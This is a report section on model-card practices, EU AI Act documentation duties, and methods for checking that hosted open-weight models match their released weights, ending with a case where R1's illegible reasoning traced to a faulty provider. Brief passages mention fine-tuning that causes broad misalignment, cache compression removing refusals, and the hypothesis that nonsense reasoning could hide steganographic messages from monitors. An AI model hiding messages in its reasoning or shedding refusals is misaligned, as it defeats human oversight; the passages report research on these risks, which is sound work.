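### What the text has to contain

Users need the inference protocol near the top of the card, with a command the developer has tested on a stated engine version. If the model has several modes, each needs its own complete set of decoding parameters. The card can give the first few words of the greedy reply beside the token IDs for a sample prompt. If a user's IDs match but the reply is nonsense, the fault is more likely to be in the engine or the weight files than in tokenization.

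To judge a model, a reader needs to know what it is for, how well it works and where it fails. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, quote a card that describes its model as "a fine-tuned model for generating tweets related to Indian politics", which at least gives the task and the topic. Many cards give less. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets*, found that 31% of the cards they examined had a heading for intended use with nothing under it. Some of these gaps come from software. The transformers library's standard training tool can generate a card with the training settings filled in but "More information needed" under intended uses and limitations.

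Entries about limitations also vary in how much they help. A reader can check and plan around a maximum input length of 1,024 tokens. The disclaimer "Not intended for production" may protect the developer, but it doesn't describe what goes wrong. Liang and colleagues found such disclaimers in 89.2% of the limitations sections on the 100 most downloaded models' cards. Another card's warning that the model "may have the same biases" as the BERT model it came from is a guess about the original, and fine-tuning could have strengthened or weakened those biases. Whoever fine-tuned the model could have run the same bias test on both models and reported the results instead.

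An evaluation entry is informative if a reader could repeat the test. Even the partial settings on Z.ai's card for GLM-5.3 are far more useful than a score alone. A card should also list important tests that the developer didn't run. For example, the entry "Refusals: not tested after quantization" keeps readers from assuming that the original model's results still apply to the quantized version.

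Someone who wants to modify the model needs the licence, a description of the training data, and the exact template used in training. They also need to know whether the developer trained the model for a particular number format, since this affects how well the model will work after further compression. For an adapter, the card should give the rank, alpha and scaling rule. Training sections often omit such details. Liang and colleagues found settings such as the number of epochs in 39.5% of filled-in training sections, a description of the data in 32.7%, and the steps of the training process in 25.1%.

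### Versions and changelogs

Because the files behind a model's name can change, users who need a fixed version can pass its commit hash as the "revision" when they load the model with transformers or vLLM. The commit includes the card as well as the weights and template, so a link to the card at that commit shows the recommendations as they stood on the day of a test. Such a link would have settled the confusion over Qwen3.6's two sets of recommended values. The owner can still delete the repository or erase its history, so anyone who has to repeat a result years later should keep a copy of the files.

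Commit messages are often too brief to explain what a change does, so the card needs a changelog. The table shows one for an invented model. The model's developer raises the first number of the version when the weights change and the second when anything else does.

| Version | What changed | Expected effect | Tests rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, 3 March | First release | – | All |
| 1.1, 20 March | Chat template | Fewer failed tool calls | Tool use and refusals |
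| 1.2, 9 April | Card | Recommended temperature corrected from 1.0 to 0.6 | None, since the published tests had used 0.6 |
| 2.0, 2 June | Weights | Fewer wrong refusals | All |

With this table, a user of version 1.0 can see that upgrading to 1.2 might change tool calls but not the weights. New weights are better released in a new repository, or at least under a new tag, because many people will keep downloading by name without reading the changelog.

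*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) describes versioning in AI documentation as "ad hoc or entirely absent" and says that major updates rarely lead to new documentation, but it doesn't count how often this happens. Its own scoring system for documentation gives only 3 of 100 points to a model's version and its history together.

A modified model's card should link to the model it was made from through the base_model field. That field gives a repository name without a commit, so the modifier has to add the commit hash in the card's text. If someone quantizes a fine-tuned model, the field should name the fine-tuned model, because the quantized copy should be checked against that version. Readers can then follow the links back to the first developer if everyone who modified the model filled in the field.

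### How complete cards are

Liang and colleagues collected data on all 74,970 model repositories that Hugging Face listed on 1 October 2022. Of these, 32,111 (43%) had a card, although the paper gives the share as 44.2%. Models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads, so most models without cards had few users.

The researchers searched the cards for keywords that indicate each standard section. They found a training section in 74.3% of cards, a limitations section in 17.4% and an evaluation section in 15.4%. Among cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% covered limitations and 47% covered evaluation. These cards were also longer, averaging 521 words compared with 191 for all cards.

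A model card can include a section but leave out the information readers need. Only 26.9% of the evaluation sections had sentences that reported results, which would be about 4% of all cards. The true share may be higher, because an analysis of sentences can miss results in tables.

Lang Oreamuno and colleagues examined the same site three months earlier. They read a random sample of 378 cards and sorted the sections by hand. A heading for intended use appeared on 52.4% of the cards, but 31% had nothing under it. That 31% appears to be a share of all the cards, in which case only about a fifth had any text on intended use. Only one card had a section on ethical considerations, and only one had a section on caveats and recommendations. Their example of a card with neither section is for a model that imitates the tweets of former US vice president Mike Pence.

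By June 2024, the number of repositories had grown to about 700,000. Chakraborti and colleagues narrowed these to 456,545 models that people could deploy, and found evaluation documentation for 15.9% and risk documentation for 2.2%. In a closer analysis of 7,902 models with open-source licences and enough information to analyse, developers who reported an evaluation were much more likely to document risks too, perhaps only because careful developers do both. But among 789 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, those with higher scores were less likely to have risk documentation.

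Mamirov and colleagues found much higher rates in 100 Hugging Face cards. Over 90% covered evaluation metrics, about 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% listed unsuitable uses. The researchers graded each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent, and many of the safety entries were only mentions.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 40.69 in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025). Among developers of open models, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, whose models are far more influential, averaged 30. Companies usually published evaluation results, but often without enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions.

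### Why the percentages are not comparable

The table shows how much the surveys differ in what they counted.

| Survey | Data from | What it covered | Evaluation | Risks or limitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lang Oreamuno and colleagues | July 2022 | 378 cards, read by hand | 6.9% (metrics) | 0.3% (caveats) |
| Liang and colleagues | October 2022 | 32,111 cards, searched by keyword | 15.4% | 17.4% |
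| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 deployable models | 15.9% | 2.2% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 cards, graded by depth | Over 90% | About 65% (safety evaluation) |
| Wan and colleagues | 2025 | 13 companies | No percentage of cards | No percentage of cards |

The 2022 surveys covered the same site only three months apart, yet their figures for caveats and limitations are 0.3% and 17.4%, probably because they defined the category differently. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues matched sections to the categories of the 2019 proposal and added others for headings that didn't fit, so they may have counted a section called "Limitations" under another category.

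The similar figures for 2022 (15.4%) and 2024 (15.9%) don't show that nothing changed, because the first is a share of models with cards and the second is a share of deployable models. As a share of all repositories, the 2022 figure would be 6.6%. The difference between 6.6% and 15.9% doesn't establish a trend either, because the 2024 survey left out undeployable models and repositories with restricted access, and identified evaluation documentation differently. Both surveys also included image, audio and other models, so neither gives a rate for language models.

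The high rates in the 2025 sample don't show a sudden improvement. Mamirov and colleagues chose its 100 cards to cover a range of model types and sizes, which can easily favour well-known models, and nearly half of the most downloaded models' cards already had an evaluation section in 2022.

Ratings of whole companies depend even more on what the researchers value. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI among the best developers, with a score of about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, tied for last place. Safety evaluations and critical risks make up 45% of Mamirov and colleagues' score. Wan and colleagues' index includes 34 indicators on the data, labour, computing power and other resources behind a model. The two assessments may also cover different models. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists Grok 3 as the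 xAI model it scored, and Mamirov and colleagues reviewed the documentation for Grok 4.1.

The Transparency Index isn't strictly comparable with its earlier editions. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, but the researchers had rewritten the indicators and added companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. They also compiled the information for six companies themselves, instead of relying only on company reports as before. Companies that write their own reports tend to score higher.

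None of these surveys measures whether someone could run a model from its card and reproduce the published behaviour. The scoring system in *AI Transparency Atlas* has no entry for the chat template or for decoding parameters such as temperature. The OSAI Index rates the openness of AI models, and its criteria for model cards cover architecture, training, fine-tuning and evaluation, but not how to run the model.

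### Documentation duties in the European Union

The EU's AI Act requires some of this documentation. In the Act, "provider" means the organisation that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name. This is usually the developer, not a hosting company, which is what "provider" means elsewhere in this report. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model usually counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text.

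A common estimate of training compute is six operations per parameter per token. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would come to 6 × 8×10⁹ × 15×10¹², or 7.2×10²³ operations, which is well above the limit. The developer of such a model has two main documentation duties:

- **For authorities:** technical documentation on the model's architecture, training, testing, data, computing resources and energy use, which the Commission's AI Office can request.
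- **For companies that build the model into their own systems:** the intended tasks, acceptable uses, input and output formats, instructions for integration, and information about the data.

Developers have to keep both up to date. "Instructions for integration" could well include the engine, template and decoding parameters, but the Commission doesn't mention them in its summary. Developers must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

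The Commission endorsed a voluntary Code of Practice in 2025 that gives developers one way to comply. Its Model Documentation Form combines the information for both audiences and marks who should receive each item. Developers enter evidence of the model's authenticity, such as a file hash, and the names and versions of any models it is based on. Including those two entries on every public card would solve much of the versioning problem. But the Code only encourages developers to publish the form's contents, so a completed form may never reach the people who download the weights.

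### The open-source exemption

Developers of free and open-source models don't have to prepare either set of documentation. Those outside the EU also don't have to appoint a representative there. To qualify for these exemptions, developers must let people use, modify and share the model without charge, and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. A developer who uploads weights with an empty card would have trouble claiming them. Developers who qualify still need the copyright policy and training-data summary.

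These conditions are easier to meet than the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, which requires a description of the training data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the required description. That omission alone would not exclude them from the EU exemption, but a restrictive licence would.

The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ operations. An 8-billion-parameter model like the one above takes far fewer. A 405-billion-parameter model trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would take about 3.6×10²⁵, so its developer would have to provide the full documentation even with an open licence.

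### When a modifier takes on the duties

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes a provider in the legal sense only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this threshold is 2.4×10²³ operations. Fully fine-tuning the model on 10 million tokens would take about 4.8×10¹⁷ operations, or one 500,000th of the threshold. Reaching the threshold would take about 5 trillion tokens.

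A modifier who crosses the threshold has to document only the changes and the new training data. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the assessment is case by case, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The threshold can also be hard to apply when the original developer hasn't disclosed its compute.

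Compute is a poor measure of how much a model's behaviour has changed. Betley and colleagues caused broad misalignment by training a model on 6,000 coding examples, and compressing an attention cache can remove refusals without any training. Neither would come near the Commission's threshold of a third of the original training compute. The Commission set the threshold high to spare small developers the burden of full documentation. This is reasonable, but it means that for most modified models, the law does not require the record that users need most.

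The threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the developer's own later changes are part of the same model's lifecycle and never create a new model. Two checkpoints with different weights can therefore legally be the same model, and the developer can keep its documentation current, as required, without publishing a separate card for each.

### What changed in 2026

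The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026. Models on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. It postponed many rules for high-risk AI systems and replaced a paragraph on how the Commission assesses codes of practice, but it left Articles 51 to 55, which contain the duties for general-purpose models, unchanged. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* also concludes that the regulation neither suspends nor delays those duties.

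Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The Office expected them to have drafted their documentation already. It has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, which could help those that never receive the documentation they are entitled to.

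### Short, structured or mandatory

The best argument for short cards is that people are more likely to write and read them. Users in a Hugging Face study found the sections on uses and limitations the hardest to write. In an experiment by Liang and colleagues, a Hugging Face employee wrote cards for 42 popular models. Each card took about 40 minutes and ran to almost 600 words. That is little work for a popular model, though it doesn't include running new tests. A short card can also link to files that contain the details, as long as the links point to fixed versions.

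Structured fields make cards easier to search and compare. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in their survey, including 97 for usage information. They recommend adding a core of 20 to 30 machine-readable fields to existing cards, so that developers don't have to learn another standard. Software could then check that the base model exists, that the hash matches the files and that the card gives a temperature for every mode.

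Making fields mandatory doesn't ensure that anyone fills them in. Lang Oreamuno and colleagues checked 321 dataset cards from Hugging Face, which required a standard set of headings. Every card had all the main sections, but more than half of the subsections were empty on at least 57% of the cards. The section on considerations for using the data had full or partial content on only 9% of cards. A strict rule could also lead hobbyists to enter meaningless text or upload their models elsewhere.

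Automation has worked better. In the 2022 cards, the tools that trained the models automatically wrote 542 of the 639 environmental impact sections. Training and environmental impact were also the only sections that became more common over time. The same approach would work for most of the inference protocol, since the software that loads or trains a model already has the commit, number format and template.

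The most practical model card probably has a small set of mandatory fields that software can fill in and check: the licence, the base model and its commit, the file hashes, the chat template and the default decoding parameters. Limitations and intended uses need a person's judgement, so they should remain free text, with "not tested" as an acceptable answer. Platforms could require more for widely downloaded models, because a missing entry affects more people and the developer is more likely to have the resources to supply it.

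## Checking that a hosted copy matches the released model

Even a complete model card describes only the files its developer released. Customers of a hosting company can't hash the weights on its servers or read the chat template it uses. They must judge whether the hosted copy behaves like the released model from its name, its price and its replies.

### What a provider can change

Customers often suspect the number format first, because a model is cheaper to run with fewer bits per number. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited nine providers of Meta's Llama models, and only two disclosed optimisations that could alter the replies. Together AI mentioned quantization, which reduces the number of bits, and Fireworks AI mentioned semantic caching, which reuses a stored reply when a new question resembles an old one.

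A provider can also change the chat template or add a hidden system prompt. Outsiders can detect some of these changes because providers report the number of input tokens for each request. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared this number with a count based on the official template for 75 endpoints (hosted copies of a model) on OpenRouter. The two counts differed for 44% of the endpoints.

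That figure overstates how common hidden prompts are, because it also includes counts that are too low or that vary between identical requests. Only nine endpoints reported the same number of extra tokens each time, and the most was 25, for Llama 3.2 3B. Five of the nine reported exactly one extra token, which could be a nearly empty system message or a doubled start token like the one Ollama added.

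Providers set their own limits on context length and decide which parameters to support. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open-weight models in the last quarter of 2025. They found that list prices for a model varied less between providers than context lengths, interfaces and error handling did. A long document may therefore fit one provider's limit but exceed another's. The researchers didn't test whether different providers' replies were equivalent. They work for a company that runs a routing service and benefits if customers think providers differ.

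Tool calls can fail even when the model writes them correctly. The provider's software has to find the call in the model's output and convert it into a structured request. If it misses the call, the customer receives ordinary text and the tool never runs, which looks like a mistake by the model.

### What a router adds

With a router, the provider can change from one request to the next. According to OpenRouter's *Provider Routing*, the service by default picks a provider at random, favoring those with a good combination of price, speed and reliability. It adjusts this weighting within minutes as conditions change. The choice also depends on whether tool calls are well formed, but not on whether replies match those of the released model.

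A change in the share of requests each provider handles can create a false difference between two experimental conditions. Suppose a model scores 70% with provider A and 60% with provider B. On Monday, 80% of a researcher's baseline requests go to A, so the average score is 68%. On Tuesday, the researcher tests a new prompt, but A is busy and gets only 30% of the requests, so the average is 63%. The new prompt seems to lower the score by five points. Asking more questions would make this false result look more certain.

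Routers can also affect which parameters are applied. In September 2025, OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* warned that a request could go to a provider that didn't support all the request's parameters and would ignore the ones it didn't recognise. Users can rule out such providers with the require_parameters setting, which is off by default.

### A million classifications

Higton, Tucker and Barrie (2026), in *Request routing services undermine the reproducibility of open weight LLMs*, measured how much this matters for a common task in social science. They used eight models on 33 providers through OpenRouter to label sentences from British party manifestos by ideology, repeating each classification 100 times. They also ran five model configurations on their own hardware, and collected about one million labels in total.

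Through OpenRouter, the share of sentences that got the same label all 100 times ranged from 26% to 92%, depending on the model. This is a strict standard, because a model that gives a sentence an unusual label once in 100 tries on average has only about a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of giving it 100 identical labels. Even the 26% figure is therefore compatible with fairly consistent individual labels, though a second team that ran the study once would still get some different labels.

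For five of the eight models, most of the variance was within providers, so using a single provider would have removed less than half of it. Changes in batch size probably explain some of the variance within providers, and a provider may also run several differently configured servers under one name.

On Higton and colleagues' own hardware, the task was perfectly reproducible at temperature 0, probably because no other customers' requests shared the server.

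### Comparisons of gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis tested OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on several providers, running the AIME 2025 mathematics problems 32 times on each with the reasoning effort set to high. Willison (2025), in *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers*, reports that six providers had a median score of 93.3%. Amazon scored 83.3%, Microsoft's Azure 80.0%, and CompactifAI, which sells heavily compressed models, 36.7%.

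A Microsoft employee explained that Azure had been running an old version of vLLM that ignored the reasoning-effort setting, so every request ran at medium effort. After Microsoft fixed this, Azure's score rose to 93.3%. A customer couldn't have predicted the problem from the number format, and replies at medium effort would have looked normal.

*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) later compared 19 endpoints for the same model, but its figures conflict. The results table and the discussion give a gap of 9.5 points in AIME 2025 scores (41.5% to 51.0%), while the table's caption and the list of contributions give 12.5. The abstract reports differences of up to 12 points in similarity to a reference endpoint, but the table shows 8.2 for this model. The appendix lists 24 endpoints for the model instead of 19. The table's gaps are the safer figures because they follow from the minimum and maximum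 scores beside them.

Even a 9.5-point range is hard to interpret. The six endpoints labelled FP8 or Turbo scored an average of 9.0 points below the reference, while the other 13 matched it on average. If the range across all 19 is 9.5 points, no endpoint in the better group can have scored more than half a point above that group's average. Sampling on a 30-question test would normally produce a wider spread, unless each endpoint's score was averaged over hundreds of runs.

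The choice of reference is another problem. Gao, Wang and Yu used an endpoint from the chip company Cerebras that they describe as BF16. Kundel (2025) explains in *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* that OpenAI released the weights of the expert layers, which make up most of the model, only in the 4-bit format MXFP4. Converting these weights to BF16 can preserve their values, but a copy running the released files would have been a better reference.

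None of the 19 endpoints came close to the 93.3% that most providers reached in Artificial Analysis's test, so the two tests probably used different settings, such as reasoning effort or output length. Together, the two tests are good evidence that endpoints for the same model can differ, but *Token Arena* is not a reliable measure of how much they differ.

### The Kimi Vendor Verifier

Moonshot AI has published tests for providers that host its Kimi models. It built the first version because Kimi K2 performed differently across providers. After Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K2 Thinking, users reported strange benchmark scores, and Moonshot traced many of them to wrong decoding parameters. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot's own service then began to enforce a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 whenever the model reasons. It also checks that customers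 send the model's earlier reasoning back correctly.

The first step tests whether a provider enforces the required parameters. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, which documents an adapted version of this step, describes 11 short requests for each mode. One sets no parameters. Five each set one parameter (temperature, top-p, one of the two repetition-related penalties, or the number of replies) to its required value, and five set one of these parameters to a wrong value. The provider should accept the first six and reject the other five. Timeouts and server failures don't count as rejections, so an unreliable provider can't pass by accident.

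Passing this check shows only that the provider refuses wrong values, since it could still use different ones internally. Researchers often run models at temperature 0, but the rule requires compliant providers to refuse that setting in reasoning mode, so researchers have to sample repeatedly or run the weights themselves.

A provider that passes the parameter check moves on to five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Faults it can expose | Score on Moonshot's service |
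|---|---|---|
| OCRBench (text in images) | Basic failures in image handling, within five minutes | 91.0 |
| MMMU-Pro, images | Mistakes in preparing images for the model | 78.8 |
| AIME 2025, 32 runs | Cache faults and quantization damage that short replies hide | 98.4 |
| Tool calls | Missed, unnecessary or malformed calls | Used as the baseline |
| SWE-bench | Failures in long programming tasks | Not given |

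The AIME replies can be up to 98,304 tokens long, which gives small errors time to build up. For tool calls, the version in EvalScope's *k2 verifier* sends 2,000 of Moonshot's prompts to the provider and compares its decisions with those of Moonshot's service. Let a be the number of requests on which both call a tool, b the number on which only the provider does, and c the number on which only Moonshot's service does. The score is

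F1 = 2a / (2a + b + c)

If a is 800, b is 100 and c is 200, F1 is 1,600/1,900, or 84%. A separate measure, schema accuracy, is the share of calls whose arguments have the format the tool requires.

F1 measures agreement with Moonshot's service, which could itself be wrong about when to call a tool. Even two runs of the same system would not agree perfectly at a temperature of 1.0. For K2 Thinking, Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* set the threshold at 73% in November 2025. This allows for variation from sampling, but a hosted copy with a moderate fault could still pass.

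The whole procedure took Moonshot about 15 hours on two servers with eight NVIDIA H20 processors each. That is practical for a provider preparing to launch a model, but not for a customer who wants a daily check. The parameter check uses almost no resources, so customers can repeat it often.

### What the verifier found in vLLM

A vLLM contributor found serious faults when testing Kimi K2 with an earlier version of the verifier. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* reports that only 218 tool calls succeeded at first, compared with 1,286 through Moonshot's own service. Two of the three causes affected the prompt. vLLM dropped an instruction telling the template to open the assistant's turn, so the model often continued the conversation as plain text. vLLM also converted empty messages into a list, which the template printed into the prompt as code. The third cause was a parser that discarded valid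 tool calls if their identifiers were slightly irregular.

After fixes to the template, 1,007 of 1,325 attempted calls succeeded, and F1 was 83.57%. Many of the remaining failures were calls to tools that weren't listed in the request. Moonshot's service prevents these with an extra component, the Enforcer, that limits which tokens the model can generate. The service also corrects the identifiers of earlier tool calls before passing them to the model.

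Moonshot's baseline therefore reflects the released weights plus software that vLLM did not have. A provider could run the checkpoint exactly as released and still score lower than Moonshot, so a low score doesn't prove that the provider altered the model.

Moonshot also competes with the providers it tests. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* presents the verifier as a way to choose a provider by performance, and also says that Moonshot's own service delivers "a major performance boost" for tool calls. Most of the code is public, so other people can check the results, but Moonshot has not released the SWE-bench part. An independent organisation that ran the released weights on its own servers would provide a more neutral baseline.

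### Tests from other developers

OpenAI publishes a similar test for its gpt-oss models. The first part sends requests that require tools, then checks the model's choice of tool and the format of the response. Kundel says a provider should have no invalid requests and should score above 90% on both the share of tasks that succeed in at least one of several attempts and the share that succeed in every attempt.

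Kundel describes this part as largely a smoke test, a quick check for major faults. The second part reruns AIME with 16 attempts per problem, GPQA with eight, and HealthBench, a test of health conversations, with one. The provider's scores should be "similar" to OpenAI's, but the guide doesn't specify how close they must be. With so few attempts on AIME, a difference of several points could be due to chance.

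Meta's Llama Stack project has tests for ordinary chat, image input, structured output and tool calls that users can run on many providers. These tests check that the interface works as expected, so a heavily compressed model could pass all of them.

### Model Equality Testing

Customers can also test a hosted copy without the developer's help. Gao, Liang and Guestrin treat the problem as a two-sample test, a statistical check of whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. The tester runs the released weights on hardware they control and compares the replies with the provider's replies to the same prompts, using the same decoding parameters. An average of ten replies per prompt for 20 to 25 prompts can be enough.

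The test measures how similar two replies are by counting the positions at which they have the same token or character. It then compares the average similarity within each set with the average similarity between the sets:

D = S(reference, reference) + S(provider, provider) − 2 × S(reference, provider)

S is the average number of positions at which two replies to the same prompt match. Suppose the two reference replies are "The city is" and "The town is", and the provider's are "A city is" and "A town is". If we compare the replies word by word, those within each set match at two positions. Replies from different sets match at 1.5 positions on average, so D is 2 + 2 − (2 × 1.5), or 1. If both sets came from the same model, D would average zero over many repetitions.

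To decide whether D is too large to be due to chance, the tester can pool the replies to each prompt, divide them at random into two new sets, and calculate D again. Repeating this many times shows what values to expect if the source makes no difference. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled values are at least as large as the original, the tester concludes that the provider's replies differ from the reference.

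In simulations, the test detected altered models with a median probability of 77.4%. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which slightly shifts word choice so that software can later recognise the text. The test was much less able to distinguish FP16 from FP32. When a different model replaced the original, the test almost always detected the substitution, except when both models were from the Llama family, where the detection rate fell to about 75%.

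Gao, Liang and Guestrin then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024. They used a stricter 1% threshold and flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the FP32 and the FP16 versions. Eleven endpoints failed, including all of Perplexity's. The results are too old to show whether these providers would pass today, but an audit with one set of prompts cost less than a dollar, so customers can afford to check.

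A failed test doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. On HumanEval's programming problems, the distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy (R² = 0.39). Passing doesn't prove that the weights are identical either, since Together AI's endpoints passed every test even though the company disclosed that it used quantization. The paper discloses that Percy Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

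*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test much weaker. When quantized versions replaced smaller models, the chance of detection was always below 20% and usually close to 5%, about the false-alarm rate at the usual threshold. The type of quantization may explain part of the disagreement. When Wang, Zhao and colleagues tried the test on two models, it detected both 4-bit versions but neither 8-bit version.

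### False alarms from hidden prompts

A significant difference in text doesn't show that a provider has changed the weights. Wang, Zhao and colleagues kept the weights of five small models unchanged and added one of three system messages: a single space, "You are a helpful assistant", or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens. Model Equality Testing rejected equality for 10 of the 15 combinations of model and message, including three of the five with the single space.

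Even a blank system message can add control tokens to the model's input and so change the probabilities of its first words. Comparing replies position by position then exaggerates the difference. If a hidden prompt makes the model begin with "Sure," every later character shifts, and two otherwise identical replies match at few positions.

AgentProv is meant to avoid this by comparing the model's choice of tools instead of its wording. A typical request is to schedule a team meeting, with four calendar tools that have different names but identical descriptions. Models tend to favor the same tools consistently in such cases. The test presents 20 such choices, 50 times each, and compares how often the reference and the hosted copy pick each tool. It falsely rejected one of the 15 combinations and, in another experiment, distinguished all 630 pairs of different checkpoints.

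AgentProv can miss changes that matter. It accepted a 4-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B, although it rejected a 4-bit Llama 3.1 8B. Of nine real OpenRouter endpoints, AgentProv accepted seven and Model Equality Testing accepted one, but nobody outside the providers knows which results were right. A provider could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. When half of the replies came from GPT-4o mini, the mixture passed as GPT-4o.

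If a hidden prompt changes the replies, whether that counts as a false alarm depends on what the customer wants to know. It would be unfair to accuse the provider of substituting a model, but the change is a problem for a researcher who needs replies like those of the released model. It makes sense to compare the text first, to find any difference, and then use token counts and tool choices to narrow down the cause.

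### A procedure for users

Differences between providers have already cast doubt on a published finding about DeepSeek R1, so researchers who use hosted models should plan these checks before collecting data.

1. Pin the provider. On OpenRouter, this means listing one provider under "only", turning off allow_fallbacks and turning on require_parameters. If the list contains two providers, the router will choose between them. Requests will fail when the provider is unavailable, but that is better than an unnoticed switch. Pinning can't stop the provider from changing its own software, and it leaves the variation that Higton and colleagues found within providers.

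2. Log every request and keep the raw response. The log should include the provider that answered, the model identifier, the time, all parameters, the token counts and the reason the reply ended. Most of this information comes from the provider, however, so it may not reveal a different number format or a silent update.

3. Compare the provider's input token count with a local count for a few prompts. A constant surplus suggests added text. Some official Llama templates insert a date that providers may legitimately leave out, so a small deficit can be harmless. The check also can't detect a replacement of the same length.

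4. Run a small reference set before the study, both on the hosted copy and on the released checkpoint. About 25 prompts from the study's own material with ten replies each would suit Model Equality Testing. If the study uses tools or long inputs, the set should too. A set this small can miss mild quantization and any fault that its prompts don't trigger. If the model is too large to run locally, the developer's published scores are a weaker substitute.

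5. Repeat the reference set during the study and at the end, at different times of day. If one request in 20 reaches a faulty server, 60 requests have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once, though one bad reply may be hard to recognise. A fault that comes and goes between checks will escape notice. Sending the requests for different experimental conditions in random order protects comparisons between them, because a change at the provider then affects all conditions about equally. It doesn't protect the absolute scores.

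6. Use controlled hardware, either owned or rented, if the conclusion depends on small differences or exact repetition. The researcher can then fix the checkpoint, engine and settings. This is expensive for the largest models, and a private installation can repeat its own mistakes perfectly. The first vLLM run of Kimi K2 used the released weights and still lost most of its tool calls, so a private copy also needs to pass the developer's tests.

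If the reference set reveals a difference that nobody can explain, the results may still be worth publishing. They should be published with the provider's name and the request dates, because they describe that hosted copy and may not hold for the released model.

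## Whether these practices change results and decisions

Recording settings, testing altered models and checking providers take time and money. These practices could be worthwhile if they expose errors, lead developers and providers to change what they do, or help users make better decisions. There is good evidence that they expose errors, but it is much harder to show that they change anyone's behaviour, because providers keep adjusting their systems anyway and controlled trials are rare.

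### Illegible reasoning in DeepSeek R1

Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, reported that DeepSeek's open-weight model R1 often wrote nonsense in its reasoning before giving a coherent answer. Some safety researchers hope to detect harmful intentions by reading a model's reasoning, which won't work if the reasoning is unreadable. Jose suggested several explanations, including steganography, in which the apparent nonsense would contain a hidden message.

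For the R1 test, Jose removed the answer options from the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond and collected three replies to each through OpenRouter. GPT-4o then scored how hard the reasoning was to read. The blogger nostalgebraist, who had often used R1, thought the nonsense in R1's reasoning looked like the output of a badly configured server, and reran Jose's code with another provider to check (*R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, 2026).

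| | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Replies scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The illegibility score fell by 2.0, which is too much for chance to explain. The standard error is only about 0.2, even if the three replies to each question count as one observation. Correct answers rose by only about one standard error, but incorrect answers fell by about three.

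On the questions where Targon's reasoning was worst, 78% of its answers were incorrect, compared with 48% of Novita's. This comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because it only includes questions on which Targon happened to do badly. Targon might also have done better on a second run, but it no longer offers R1, so this can't be checked.

By the time of the rerun, only Novita and Azure offered the model on OpenRouter. At first nostalgebraist used both, then dropped Azure because many of its replies had no final answer. The reasoning had apparently used up the output limit. Choosing a provider after seeing results is usually a weakness, but here the reason was missing answers, and the gap between Targon and Novita doesn't depend on Azure.

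The rerun shows that two providers' copies of R1 behaved differently, but it can't show which one matched the released model. DeepSeek has withdrawn R1 from its own service, so there is no official deployment to compare them with. The accuracy figures suggest that Targon's copy was faulty. Someone with enough hardware could test this by running the released weights.

Jose called the rerun "pretty convincing" and accepted that bad inference set-ups had contaminated the results, so some of the paper's claims lacked good evidence. Jose had chosen providers by OpenRouter's labels, and wrote that testing how well each provider's copy of the model answered questions would have been better. Other readers had told Jose that the grader gave inflated scores to reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

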